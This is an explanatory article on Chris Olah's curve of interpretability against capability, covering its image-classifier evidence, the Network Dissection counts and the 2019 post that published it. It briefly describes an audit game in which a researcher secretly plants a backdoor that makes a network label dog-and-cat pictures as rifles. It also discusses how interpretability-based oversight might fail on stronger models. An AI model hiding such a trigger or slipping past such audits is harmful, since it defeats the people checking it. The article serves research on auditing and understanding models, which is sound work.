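# The curve of interpretability against capability: Chris Olah's sketch, its evidence and its later use as a forecast

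## What the curve plots and the terms needed to read it

Around 2017, the AI researcher Chris Olah drew a graph for a talk. It shows roughly how easy artificial neural networks are for people to understand as they become more capable. On the graph, very simple models are easy to understand, somewhat stronger ones are hard, models with about human ability are easier, and models beyond that are hard again.

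Nobody writes the rules that a neural network follows. A training procedure adjusts thousands or millions of numbers until the network's outputs are good, and researchers then have to work out what those numbers do together. The field that attempts this is called interpretability. The word also means how well people can understand a given network, and Olah plotted interpretability in this second sense on the vertical axis.

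Olah worked at Google Brain, then led interpretability research at OpenAI, and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. He also co-founded Distill, a web journal of interactive articles on machine learning. Its volunteer editors paused the journal in July 2021 because they were burnt out and no longer believed that a journal was the right form for the work (Distill, 2021).

### The shape of the drawing

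The graph became public in November 2019, when the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), included it in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a summary of Olah's opinions. In a comment on a later forum post, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah recalled that he had made the graph for a talk and meant it as a vague intuition.

The curve plots interpretability on the vertical axis against model strength on the horizontal axis. Neither axis has numbers, but human performance is marked some way along the horizontal one. The curve starts high at the left, with simple models such as linear regression, which multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results. It then dips into the valley of confused abstractions. An abstraction here is a general concept, such as "wheel" or "dog", that a network extracts from raw input. On Olah's account, models in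 the valley are too weak to represent the right concepts and use muddled substitutes. The curve then climbs to a peak at around human performance, the region of crisp abstractions, where a model's concepts are clean and match human ones. Past the peak it falls again through increasingly alien abstractions, which are still clean but unfamiliar to people.

It is unclear from evhub's text whether the peak is higher or lower than the starting point, and the comparison would mean little without a scale. The graph shows only the direction of the curve in each stretch.

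The curve falls, rises, then falls again. The equation y = 3x − x³, plotted from x = −2 to x = 2, has the same general shape, with one low turning point and one high one. Some people now call Olah's graph an "inverted U", but an inverted U has only the high turning point, so the name fits only if one leaves out the simplest models and starts from the low point. The phrase doesn't appear in the 2019 post or its comments. It was applied later, and its origin is unclear.

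The choice of shape affects what counts as evidence. On Olah's graph, a very small network should at first become harder to understand as it gets stronger, while on an inverted U it should become easier from the start. If a study finds that stronger models are harder to understand, the result fits two stretches of Olah's graph, the descent into the valley and the descent after the peak. A defender of the graph can pick whichever suits unless someone has fixed beforehand where the models sit on the horizontal axis.

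### The parts of a network

To make claims about "concepts" inside a model, we need terms for where those concepts might be. The examples below all come from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which examines an image classifier, a network that takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a label for what is in it.

A *neuron* is a small unit of calculation that produces one number, its activation. In the networks at issue here it multiplies each input by some number, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero:

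a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

One neuron in the classifier, for instance, has a high activation when its patch of the picture contains a curved edge with a radius of about 60 pixels, facing one particular direction. A *layer* is a set of neurons at the same stage of the network that take their inputs from the stage before. Early layers respond to edges and curves, and later layers respond to floppy ears and wheels.

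The multipliers w in the formula are the *weights*, which training adjusts. Activity in the earlier neuron pushes the later one up if the weight is positive and down if it is negative. Olah and colleagues found a five-by-five grid of weights between a crude curve detector and a more refined one in a later layer, in which the positive values trace out the curve the neurons detect.

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network detects and represents, sometimes in one neuron and sometimes in a combination of several. Formally, it is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, and its value is a weighted sum of the activations of the layer's neurons. A single neuron is the special case in which all the weights but one are zero. A feature may be one that people would not have guessed. For example, the classifier has neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and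 smooth, blurry texture on the other, which apparently helps it find the edge of an object in front of an out-of-focus background.

A *circuit* is a set of features and the weights connecting them, which together carry out a recognisable computation. In the dog-head circuit, for example, the classifier has two mirrored groups of neurons over three layers, one for dog heads facing left and one for dog heads facing right. Each group inhibits the other, which sharpens the contrast. A later neuron receives positive weights from both groups, so it responds to a dog's head facing either way.

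Some neurons, called *polysemantic neurons*, respond to several unrelated things. One in this network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons make circuits much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections that can't be considered individually.

*Superposition* is a likely cause. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter et al., 2023) describes it as a network representing more features than it has neurons. In the image classifier, one layer contains a neuron that responds to cars by detecting windows above and wheels below. The next layer has no pure car neuron, and the car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs.

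This is possible because features don't have to point at exact right angles to each other. A layer of two neurons has room for two features at right angles, which do not interfere with each other, but it can also fit three features 120 degrees apart. When one of the three is present, it registers at full strength along its own direction and at minus one half along the other two, and setting negative values to zero removes the false readings. When two are present, each registers at half strength, and all three together cancel out. The arrangement therefore suits features that rarely occur in the same picture. Larger layers gain far more room this way, because n neurons allow only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n.

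In 2020, researchers disagreed about whether neural networks consist mainly of understandable features. Olah and colleagues report that some researchers thought image classifiers rely mostly on texture and that others had misread the neurons that seemed meaningful.

### Four image models

Four models of widely varying capability recur in discussions of the graph. The two smallest classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images. Softmax regression has no layer between input and output. For each of the ten digits, it multiplies the 784 pixel values by that digit's own weights and adds up the results, then converts the ten totals into probabilities. A one-hidden-layer network adds a layer of neurons between the pixels and the ten totals. This layer is called "hidden" because it is neither input nor output.

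The two larger models sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet competition. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the competition in 2012 with the eight-layer AlexNet. A Google team won the classification contest in 2014 with the 22-layer InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. The dog heads and curves above come from InceptionV1. The competition counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a model's five best guesses, and both teams averaged the predictions of several copies of their network for their winning scores.

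| Model | Year | Parameters (weights and constants) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST: 1990s | 7,850 | about 92% of digits |
| One-hidden-layer network | MNIST: 1990s | about 80,000 with 100 hidden neurons | about 98% of digits |
| AlexNet | 2012 | about 60 million | 84.7% on ImageNet, five guesses |
| InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) | 2014 | about 7 million | 93.3% on ImageNet, five guesses |

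### Which kind of capability?

The last two rows show that a stronger model can be smaller. InceptionV1 has roughly a ninth of AlexNet's parameters and makes fewer than half as many errors. Olah's axis is model strength, and he placed InceptionV1 further along it than AlexNet, though the order would be reversed on an axis of parameter count. A study that compares small and large versions of a model therefore tests his graph only to the extent that size and strength increase together. They often do within one family of models trained in the same way, but across families the smaller model can be the stronger one, as it is here.

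Accuracy on one task also differs from general ability, which makes the curve's mark for human performance hard to interpret. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, labelled 1,500 ImageNet pictures by hand and got about 5% of them wrong under the five-guess rule. InceptionV1's error rate was 6.7%, which puts it almost at the peak of the curve. Yet it can only label photographs, so by general ability it belongs far to the left. evhub clearly had general ability in mind when concluding that interpretability should stay useful up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, but the example given for the rising part of the curve was a pair of image classifiers.

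Language models are even harder to place on the horizontal axis. *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* leaves open where to put GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, because it was already better than people in some respects. Synthesis AI's *AI Safety III*, a company blog post that reproduces the graph, calls a single dimension of capabilities "a very leaky abstraction" for much the same reason: models surpass people in some domains and fail at many tasks that people do well. Such a model has no single position on the axis, so anyone who assigns it one has to say which abilities count.

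### Which kind of understanding?

The vertical axis is no better defined. In the narrowest sense, a model is interpretable if a researcher can look at what activates its individual neurons or features and say what each one represents, such as "curves" or "dog heads". Many of a model's neurons can be interpretable in this sense while the model as a whole remains poorly understood. Olah and colleagues had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons and believed that most of them were understandable, but still wrote that they had only scratched the surface of a single vision model.

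Accounting for a whole model is a much larger ambition. evhub describes Olah's hope as a kind of reverse compilation, which would turn a network into code that people can read, even if the code were as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. In the comments, Gabriel Goh, Olah's colleague at OpenAI, proposed a working test, which was that the readable version should be able to replace the original network with no loss of accuracy. Few results in interpretability come near that standard. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post later, pointed out why success with single concepts might not lead to an account of the whole model. People easily understand one another's concepts, but neuroscientists still struggle to recover those concepts from the wiring of the brain.

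The vertical axis can measure either the share of a model that people can explain or the amount. One commenter on *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* suggested that people may understand nearly everything a tiny model does, but that it does very little. Counting explained abilities instead of the explained fraction could therefore produce a quite different curve for the same models.

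How easy a model is to understand also depends on the effort needed to explain it. Even if a team can explain a model after several years of work, few people would call it easy to understand. The strictest version of this idea is simulatability, which *how transparency changed over time* explains as a person's ability to work through a model's decision in their head and predict what it will do with new inputs. A short list of rules meets this standard. Taken literally, the standard rules out even softmax regression on MNIST, because nobody multiplies 784 pixels by 784 weights in their head. However, one can print the weights for each digit as a small picture and see at a glance which pixels count for or against that digit.

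The meaning of interpretability on Olah's graph seems to shift among these senses from left to right. Linear regression is high on the curve because a person can understand the entire model with little work. The rise out of the valley depends on a narrower property, the clarity of individual concepts. Olah explained the final descent in a comment on evhub's post, saying he expected abstractions that are extremely useful to anyone who can absorb them but that take increasing effort to understand. A model on that last slope might still be interpretable neuron by neuron, and even as a whole, to someone with enough time.

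## The observations on image classifiers behind the sketch, up to 2017

Olah drew the graph after several years of looking inside image classifiers, and his observations of them are the only evidence he is known to have based the graph on. No slides or recording of the talk seem to be public. The closest surviving document is MIT CSAIL's *Interpretability and Safety*, the abstract of a seminar Olah gave at MIT shortly before he moved to OpenAI. It covers what the parts of a network detect and how they fit together, but it doesn't mention the graph.

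In the comment where he recalled the talk, Olah listed five kinds of image model, from weakest to strongest, and judged how hard each is to understand. He considered softmax regression on MNIST easy and a network with one hidden layer on the same digits very hard. Larger convolutional networks on MNIST or on CIFAR, a collection of tiny colour photographs, were perhaps slightly easier. AlexNet was noticeably easier than those, and InceptionV1 noticeably easier still. He called these qualitative impressions, neither rigorous nor systematic.

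### Ten templates, then a hundred fragments

The two digit models are small enough to write out in full. In softmax regression, the total for digit k depends on the brightness x of the 784 pixels:

z_k = b_k + w_k1·x₁ + w_k2·x₂ + … + w_k784·x₇₈₄

The probability of digit k is proportional to e raised to the power z_k. Every weight belongs to one pixel and one digit, so the weights for each digit form a readable picture. The picture for 0 typically has a ring of positive weights around a negative centre, so ink on the ring counts towards 0 and ink in the centre counts against it. Each picture works as a template, and the model only measures how well each of the ten templates fits.

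Only the differences between templates affect the probabilities. Adding the same number to a pixel's weight in all ten templates shifts all ten totals equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. To find out why 3 scored higher than 8 on some image, one can subtract the template for 8 from the template for 3, which gives a single picture. Each pixel contributes its brightness in the image times its value in that picture, and these contributions are added together.

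Now put 100 neurons between the pixels and the totals. Each neuron j has its own 784 weights v, and each total is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations:

h_j = max(0, c_j + v_j1·x₁ + … + v_j784·x₇₈₄)

z_k = b_k + u_k1·h₁ + … + u_k100·h₁₀₀

One can still print each neuron's incoming weights as a picture, but the pictures tend to show blotches and bits of stroke that don't match any digit or recognisable part of one. Training rewards only the accuracy of the final totals, so it doesn't push individual neurons towards having a meaning of their own. Each neuron also feeds all ten totals, so the same fragment might count towards 3 and 9 and against 4.

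The effect of a pixel now depends on the rest of the image, too. In an invented example, a pixel has a weight of 0.5 into neuron A and −0.4 into neuron B, and A and B feed into the total for the digit 3 with weights of 2 and 3. If only A is active, brightening the pixel by one unit raises the total by 1.0. If only B is active, it lowers the total by 1.2. If both are active, it lowers the total by 0.2, and if neither is active, it does nothing. So there is no general answer to whether the pixel is evidence for a 3.

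For any fixed set of active neurons, the network is equivalent to a softmax regression with ten templates specific to that set. But 100 neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ such sets, so the templates can change from one image to the next. The network is more complicated than a single softmax regression, but it makes about a quarter as many errors.

The left-hand descent of Olah's graph rests on this one pair of models, which differ in structure as well as strength. Softmax regression has no internal neurons, so it has only templates for the answers and no concepts that could be confused or crisp. The comparison shows that adding a layer of hidden neurons made a digit classifier much harder to read, but not that a somewhat stronger model is harder to read than a weaker one of the same kind.

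### From small filters to InceptionV1

A convolutional network applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position of the image. A neuron in the first layer might have a 5-by-5 filter with 25 weights, instead of 784 weights spread over the whole picture. Researchers usually treat the copies of a neuron at different positions as a single unit, or channel. In the most hesitant of his five judgements, Olah considered such networks slightly easier to understand because the filters are sometimes clean, showing, for example, a light-to-dark edge at a particular angle.

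Quite a few individual neurons started to make sense to people in AlexNet, and even more did in InceptionV1. These two models support the rise of the curve better than the rest of the series, because engineers built both for the same ImageNet task.

The earlier steps of the rise are harder to interpret. The move from a plain hidden layer to convolution changes the architecture, and a filter that does the same job at every position is easier to read whatever the model's accuracy. Nearly everything changes between the CIFAR networks and AlexNet, including the data. CIFAR's standard training set has 50,000 images, each 32 pixels wide, while ImageNet has 1.2 million larger photographs. AlexNet's neurons may be clearer because of this richer data rather than the model's greater strength. Olah later listed the data among several possible explanations for the series.

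None of the five models lies beyond the peak, so no observation on the list supports the final descent. Olah and his co-authors touched on the idea behind it in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), where they raised the possibility that a network might learn abstractions that "appear alien to us". Their example from GoogLeNet was less alien, a group of floppy-ear detectors that seem to differ slightly in the droopiness and length of the ears. They also suggested that some abstractions might look familiar but lack a good name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water.

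### False starts and DeepDream

Researchers can call a neuron in AlexNet understandable only if they have a way to find out what it responds to. This is fairly simple in the first layer, because the weights connect to the red, green and blue values of pixels. Deeper in the network, a weight connects one neuron to another, and researchers can't interpret it until they know what both neurons represent.

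Olah described his early attempts at this problem in a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He tried a topological approach. A network's layers stretch and bend the space of its inputs until the categories are separated, and topology is the study of which properties of a shape survive such bending. With two or three neurons per layer, one can draw the whole process, but Olah said the approach did not scale beyond "the most trivial systems". He also tried dimensionality reduction, which compresses a layer's hundreds of activations into a few coordinates for plotting, but that didn't work very well for him either.

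Olah eventually settled on working out what each neuron does and how the neurons connect, an approach he called almost stupidly simple. He compared neurons to the variables in a computer program and weights to its instructions, which a reader can follow if they know what the variables store.

The very small networks at the left end of the graph are easy to understand partly because the abandoned methods work only on them. Anyone studying AlexNet needs other tools, so Olah's series compares models that people study in quite different ways.

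One of those other tools grew out of DeepDream, which Alexander Mordvintsev, Olah and Mike Tyka presented on Google's research blog in June 2015. DeepDream repeatedly alters an image, usually a photograph, to increase the activations in a chosen layer. This strengthens any patterns the layer already detects faintly, so the photograph fills with eyes and animals.

The pictures were striking, but they mixed the contributions of all the neurons in a layer and so showed little about what any one neuron did. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues had already introduced the core idea of a method for single neurons in 2009, with very little to keep the images natural. In 2015, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues) added several new constraints to make the images more recognisable. Other groups tried blurring, small random shifts and image generators over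 the next year and a half. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert) drew these methods together in November 2017, more than two years after DeepDream and at about the time of Olah's talk.

### How feature visualization works

Training leaves the pictures alone and adjusts the weights. Feature visualization leaves the weights alone and adjusts a picture. The researcher chooses a target, which might be one neuron at one position, all the copies of a neuron across the image, or the total for an output category such as "goldfish". The process starts from random noise. The software calculates how much a tiny change in each pixel would raise the target's activation a, and then it changes all the pixels a little in the direction that helps:

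new image = old image + step size × (gradient of a with respect to the image)

This is gradient ascent. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and his co-authors repeated the step 2,560 times for each picture.

On its own, the procedure fills the picture with fine, high-contrast noise that activates the neuron strongly but doesn't look like anything. The noise seems to arise partly because many layers skip positions or merge neighbouring ones to save computation, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. To reduce the noise, researchers add constraints, which they call regularisation.

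One option is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or to blur the picture a little at every step, which removes noise but also weakens real edges. Another is to shift, rotate and rescale the picture slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. Olah and his co-authors shifted by up to 16 pixels, rotated by up to 5 degrees and rescaled by up to 5%. They also adjusted the picture as a sum of waves instead of pixel by pixel, and scaled the waves so that the fine ones did not dominate. The strongest constraint is to search only among the outputs of a second model that has learned to produce realistic photographs. The results look best, but it becomes unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the second model.

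Looking through real photographs for the ones that activate a neuron most is simpler than optimising a picture, but real photographs contain many things that merely occur together. If a neuron responds to photographs of dogs on grass, it may be detecting the dog, the fur or the grass. In an optimised picture, everything is there because it raised the activation, apart from artefacts of the constraints.

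*Feature Visualization* includes pictures for every channel of GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) and shows how easily one can misread a neuron. One neuron in a middle layer responds mostly to fur texture, but its optimised picture shows eyes and downward curves, which suggests that it detects the tops of dogs' heads. Its response to fur became clear when Olah and his co-authors optimised several pictures at once to differ from one another. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had curves going the other way. One of the real photographs that activated the neuron showed a spoon similar to the fur in colour and texture. The same technique showed that a neuron in a later layer responds to many types of ball.

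It also showed a polysemantic neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars. Because of such cases, Olah and his co-authors doubted that neurons are the right units for understanding a network, and they admitted to having almost no idea how to choose better ones. This account of InceptionV1, the model nearest to the graph's peak, is more guarded than the graph's word "crisp" implies.

In his review of evhub's post, Daniel Filan found the evidence from image classifiers weak. He wrote that their concepts appear close to human ones, but that it is hard to be confident they are without knowing how the network constructs them. He also pointed out that a search for an image that activates a neuron, if given enough freedom, produces a bizarre picture that resembles nothing, which suggests that people do not know what the neuron represents.

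Olah gave a partial answer in the interview with 80,000 Hours. An optimised picture is a kind of superstimulus, so extreme colours are to be expected. A line detector, for example, responds more strongly when the two sides of the line differ in colour, whatever the colours are. This explains the psychedelic look, but not how much of a picture's clarity comes from the neuron and how much from the constraints.

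The tool may also have influenced the ranking. Olah and his colleagues developed much of their method on GoogLeNet and spent far more time on it than most people spend on any network. A model will seem easier to understand if experts have studied it for years with tools tuned to it than if they have only looked at it briefly.

### Counting concept detectors

In the same year, Bau, Zhou and colleagues at MIT's computer science laboratory measured something close to Olah's vertical axis. In *Network Dissection* (2017), they counted how many neurons in a network match a concept that people have a word for. Their method needs no optimised pictures and no human judgement of each neuron, so they could apply it to many networks in the same way.

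"Network Dissection" began with Broden, a new set of 63,305 images drawn from existing collections. Human annotators had marked most of these images pixel by pixel with labels such as "car", "wheel" or "wood", and software had added colour names. The labels covered 1,197 concepts, divided into scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours.

For each neuron, which here means a whole channel, they recorded its activation at every position of every image and set a threshold that only the highest 0.5% of values exceed. They enlarged each map of activations to the size of the image and marked the area above the threshold. Then they compared that area with the area that the annotators had marked for each concept, using a score called intersection over union (IoU):

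IoU = pixels in both areas ÷ pixels in at least one of them

They summed both counts over the whole image set before dividing. If a neuron's best score was above 0.04, they called it a detector for the concept with that score. Their main measure was the number of *unique detectors*, meaning the number of different concepts that at least one neuron detects, so ten dog detectors count as one.

A threshold of 0.04 is lenient. Suppose a neuron marks 100 pixels, annotators have marked 100 pixels as "dog", and 8 pixels are in both areas. The union has 192 pixels, so the score is 8/192, or about 0.042, and the neuron passes. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. They also asked online workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to check the labels for an AlexNet that recognises scenes. In the last convolutional layer, the workers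 accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of human-written labels. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels.

ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. VGG, a fairly plain network from Oxford, competed in the 2014 ImageNet contest, as did GoogLeNet. ResNet, a much deeper network from Microsoft, won in 2015. The error rates below come from the slides that Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) presented with *Network Dissection*. GoogLeNet's rate is higher than the 6.7% of its contest entry, which averaged the predictions of several copies.

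| Network | Layers with weights | Channels in last convolutional layer | ImageNet error, five guesses | Rank by unique detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8 | 256 | 15.3% | 4 |
| VGG-16 | 16 | 512 | 8.5% | 2 |
| GoogLeNet | 22 | 1,024 | 7.8% | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 152 | 2,048 | 4.4% | 1 |

This agrees with Olah that GoogLeNet is ahead of AlexNet, the only comparison both made. ResNet, which Olah did not list, extends the trend to a stronger model. VGG is an exception, because it makes slightly more errors than GoogLeNet but has more unique detectors. This exception seems to depend on the training data. Bau and colleagues trained some networks on ImageNet and others on Places, a collection of photographs sorted by type of scene. In their chart, VGG is ahead of GoogLeNet among the networks trained on Places but slightly behind it among those trained on ImageNet, the task Olah had in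 mind.

*Network Dissection* did not cover any digit classifiers, so it provides no evidence about the valley in the curve or the first part of the rise after it.

### What else differs between the networks

The last convolutional layer of ResNet has eight times as many channels as AlexNet's, and a network with more channels has more chances to match a concept. The counts for objects alone show the size of this effect. They come from *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a short workshop paper by Zhou, Bau and Torralba. The last column divides their count of different objects by the number of channels.

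| Network and training data | Channels that detect objects | Different objects detected | Different objects per 100 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 49 of 256 | 21 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 858 of 2,048 | 75 | 3.7 |
| AlexNet, Places | 81 of 256 | 40 | 15.6 |
| ResNet-152, Places | 774 of 2,048 | 84 | 4.1 |

ResNet detects more different objects than AlexNet, and a larger share of its channels detect some object (42% against 19% when both are trained on ImageNet). But relative to its size, it detects fewer different objects. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) calculated a similar ratio for all types of concept and found that VGG had the highest. They preferred the plain number of unique detectors because it reflects how wide a range of concepts a network covers. That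 is reasonable, but the share of channels is more relevant to what fraction of a network people can understand.

Bau and colleagues also tested width directly. They removed AlexNet's final fully connected layers and tripled the number of channels in the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768. Accuracy fell by half a percentage point, but the network had many more unique detectors. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 channels, added few more. Some of the gap in unique detectors between AlexNet and the wider networks may therefore have nothing to do with capability.

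Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, had the opposite effect. It raised AlexNet's accuracy on Places from 50.0% to 50.5% but sharply reduced the number of detectors. The training task also mattered. AlexNets trained on tasks without human labels, such as restoring colour to grey photographs, had many texture detectors but few object detectors.

In the most telling experiment, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the 256 activations in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, replacing each one with a weighted mixture of all of them. The network gives exactly the same answers if the next layer reverses the rotation, but the rotated version had 80% fewer unique detectors. They concluded that interpretability is a separate quality from accuracy and that researchers have to measure it separately.

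This result rules out a strict law tying the number of detectors to a network's strength. It is weaker evidence against Olah's graph, because Olah was describing what tends to come out of ordinary training, which doesn't include rotating the network afterwards. The rotated network also still contains the same features as directions in its activation space. They no longer line up with single neurons, but a researcher who knew the rotation could undo it. The experiment mostly shows how much the count depends on looking at one neuron at a time.

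The study's cleanest comparison of weaker and stronger models follows a single AlexNet through training, so architecture, width and data all stay the same. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training iterations and became more numerous as training went on. This fits the rising part of the curve. However, Olah's list consists of small, fully trained models, which are not equivalent to a half-trained AlexNet.

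*Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) examined units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that earlier researchers had described as object detectors, and found that they often failed to respond to the object or responded to pictures without it. A neuron can therefore pass the test in *Network Dissection* and still be unreliable for telling whether a picture contains a dog. This weakens the idea that the networks near the peak have clean, human concepts in single neurons, although a network could still represent such a concept across several neurons that are each unreliable.

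Another limit of the method is that it counts a neuron as a detector only if its concept is among the 1,197 in Broden, as Bau and colleagues acknowledged. It does not count a neuron with a muddled concept, or one with a precise and useful concept that people have never named. Olah's graph places the first kind in the valley and the second on the final slope, so a low count of detectors could mean that a network is in either part of the curve.

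## The first published version, November 2019

Evan Hubinger made the graph public on 1 November 2019, in a long post summarizing how Olah thought interpretability could make advanced AI safer. The graph takes up part of one section. Hubinger warned at the start that the post grew out of many exchanges with Olah but was still an interpretation, and might not match what Olah believed.

Olah replied in the comments that the post was "a pretty accurate description of my present views". He didn't discuss the graph separately, so his reply doesn't show how confident he was in any particular part of the curve. He gave much of the credit to a wider group of researchers around Distill, and added that not all of them shared his views, especially about safety.

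### The question behind the graph

evhub listed four ways in which Olah thought interpretability could help. Researchers could audit a model before releasing it. They could design models deliberately, instead of trying changes at random and keeping whatever scores best. They could train a model on how it reaches its answers as well as on the answers themselves. Finally, they could build what Olah's circle called "microscope AI", a model that people study for what it has learned about the world and never allow to act. With Google Translate, for example, this would mean reading the linguistic knowledge stored in the network instead of asking it for translations.

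Olah's team at OpenAI was already practising audits with a game. One researcher would secretly alter a network, perhaps to make it label any picture with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another had to work out what had changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes.

None of this works on a model that nobody can understand. Microscope AI depends most on the right-hand side of the graph, because people most want to extract knowledge they don't yet have. A model with a lot of such knowledge would probably be past the peak, where the curve falls.

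The graph appears under the heading "What if interpretability breaks down as AI gets more powerful?" Olah saw his answer as one of his biggest disagreements with others in AI safety, many of whom doubted that very strong interpretability was possible.

### A network as readable code

Olah was optimistic because he hoped that a trained network could be reverse compiled into readable code. Networks seemed to him to learn meaningful features, so he thought a team willing to inspect every neuron could eventually understand them all. He accepted that the code might run to tens of millions of lines, like the Linux kernel.

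The code also had to be faithful to the network, and the commenter Wei Dai asked what "faithful" meant. Identical outputs for every input seemed impossible to him, because networks work with continuous quantities and ordinary code with discrete ones. He also couldn't see how it would work if "faithful" only meant capturing the important parts.

Gabriel Goh answered that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Identical outputs are nearly impossible because computers round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. His working definition was a readable version that can replace the network with no loss of accuracy. This allows researchers to round the weights and delete any that make no difference, but it rules out simplified approximations. He also pointed out that people can understand numerical algorithms perfectly well, such as SIFT, a hand-designed method for finding distinctive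 points in images.

A readable replacement could match a network's accuracy and still behave differently. If both classified 93.3% of pictures correctly, as InceptionV1 did, but never failed on the same picture, one would be right and the other wrong on 13.4% of the collection. Those cases would matter a great deal to an auditor looking for a rare, harmful behaviour. Goh did say that the aim was "effectively identical" behaviour, which is stricter than equal accuracy.

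Ben Pace, who helped run the forum, raised a different problem. Even if a codebase the size of the Linux kernel were readable, someone would still have to make it secure, which is typically very hard when security wasn't part of the original design. So understanding a model is only part of making it safe.

According to *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, methods that had worked on artificially simple models were failing on real language models by 2024–2025, and teams mapping the same model reported different results.

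### A mechanism for each region

evhub gave a short explanation for each part of the curve.

| Region | Why models there are easy or hard to understand | Support in the post |
|---|---|---|
| Simple models | They have few parts, and each has a plain meaning, like a coefficient in linear regression | Common knowledge about linear regression |
| Valley of confused abstractions | They lack the capacity for the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes | A theory of Olah's, with no example |
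| Crisp abstractions | They have enough capacity for concepts close to human ones | Olah's observation that InceptionV1 is more interpretable than AlexNet |
| Increasingly alien abstractions | Their concepts are still clean but no longer human ones | Conjecture |

The post's wording carefully distinguishes what Olah has observed from what he conjectures. He "has found" that stronger models tend to have clearer concepts, "has a theory" about why weaker ones don't, and "hypothesizes" that the trend will stop at around human level. The post supports only the first claim with observations of neural networks, and those networks were far from generally capable.

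An invented example shows how the valley is supposed to work. A classifier has to recognise dogs but has room for only three detectors, too few to build up a dog from ears, snout and legs. It might instead use detectors for brown fur, green backgrounds and small dark circles. Each of these occurs more often in pictures of dogs than in other pictures, and together they give a passable score. To explain this model, a researcher has to describe three half-relevant cues and all the ways they mislead it, whereas a larger model could simply have a dog detector.

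This makes sense, but capacity can't just mean the number of parameters, because InceptionV1 has far fewer than AlexNet. If the mechanism is right, capacity must mean something like the range of concepts a network can build. InceptionV1's extra layers may give it more steps to assemble the concept of a dog from simpler features.

It is also not obvious why extra capacity should lead to human concepts in particular. evhub wrote that weak models' concepts don't quite track "the real thing", which assumes that a real thing exists and that people have already found it. For image classifiers, the training data partly guarantees a match with human concepts. People chose ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which include more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a network that does well has to draw distinctions that people already draw. A system with a different goal might not need human concepts.

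The position of the peak depends on who is interpreting the model. People find human concepts easy to understand because they already have them, so on this account interpretability should be highest where a model's concepts are most like ours. A more intelligent interpreter would presumably find the peak at a higher level of capability.

Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, had independently reached a similar picture. AI Impacts interviewed him on 6 August and published *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) on 31 October, the day before the post. Shah guessed that AI systems would become more interpretable as they came to use human concepts, and that sufficiently intelligent ones would eventually find better, alien concepts. In his summary for the Alignment Newsletter, he noted the similarity to Olah's picture and said he hadn't known of Olah's views at the time. He was more optimistic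 than Olah about where the decline in interpretability begins, and thought that even systems ten times as intelligent as people would probably still use concepts that people understand. Shah's summary contains no measurements, so it adds little evidence.

### What the drawing leaves out

The graph has no units or data points. In the text, evhub mentioned linear regression, AlexNet and InceptionV1 but gave no coordinates for them. The post also gives no date for the drawing or estimate of when AI might reach the peak.

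The most serious omission is how steeply the curve falls after the peak. evhub concluded that interpretability might not stay useful "for very far past AGI", but how far depends on that slope, and the drawing is consistent with either a gentle fall or a steep one. With a gentle fall, researchers could still do useful audits on models well beyond human ability, while with a steep one their tools might stop working within a single generation of models.

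It is also somewhat unclear what the curve describes. The introduction presents the graph as Olah's view of how "transparency and interpretability tools" scale up, but the explanations that follow are about the models' own concepts. Tools improve from year to year, so a model that is very hard to understand today may be fairly easy to understand in five years, even if nothing inside it has changed. The graph cannot show the effect of better tools on the same model.

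In the Alignment Newsletter of 6 November, Matthew Barnett summarised Olah's hypothesis as the claim that more advanced models will become more interpretable because their abstractions will be more human. The summary leaves out the valley and the final decline of Olah's curve.

### Two inferences about advanced AI

evhub drew two conclusions from the graph. The first is that interpretability should be "pretty useful all the way up to and including AGI", on the condition that one accepts the graph or something like it. The second, which evhub marked as a personal opinion, is that the final decline is just an artefact of having a human overseer. With an "amplified" overseer, meaning roughly a person who works with the help of AI systems, interpretability might keep rising or level off.

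The post does not spell out the steps. The first conclusion seems to need five premises:

1. Among image classifiers, stronger models have clearer and more human concepts.
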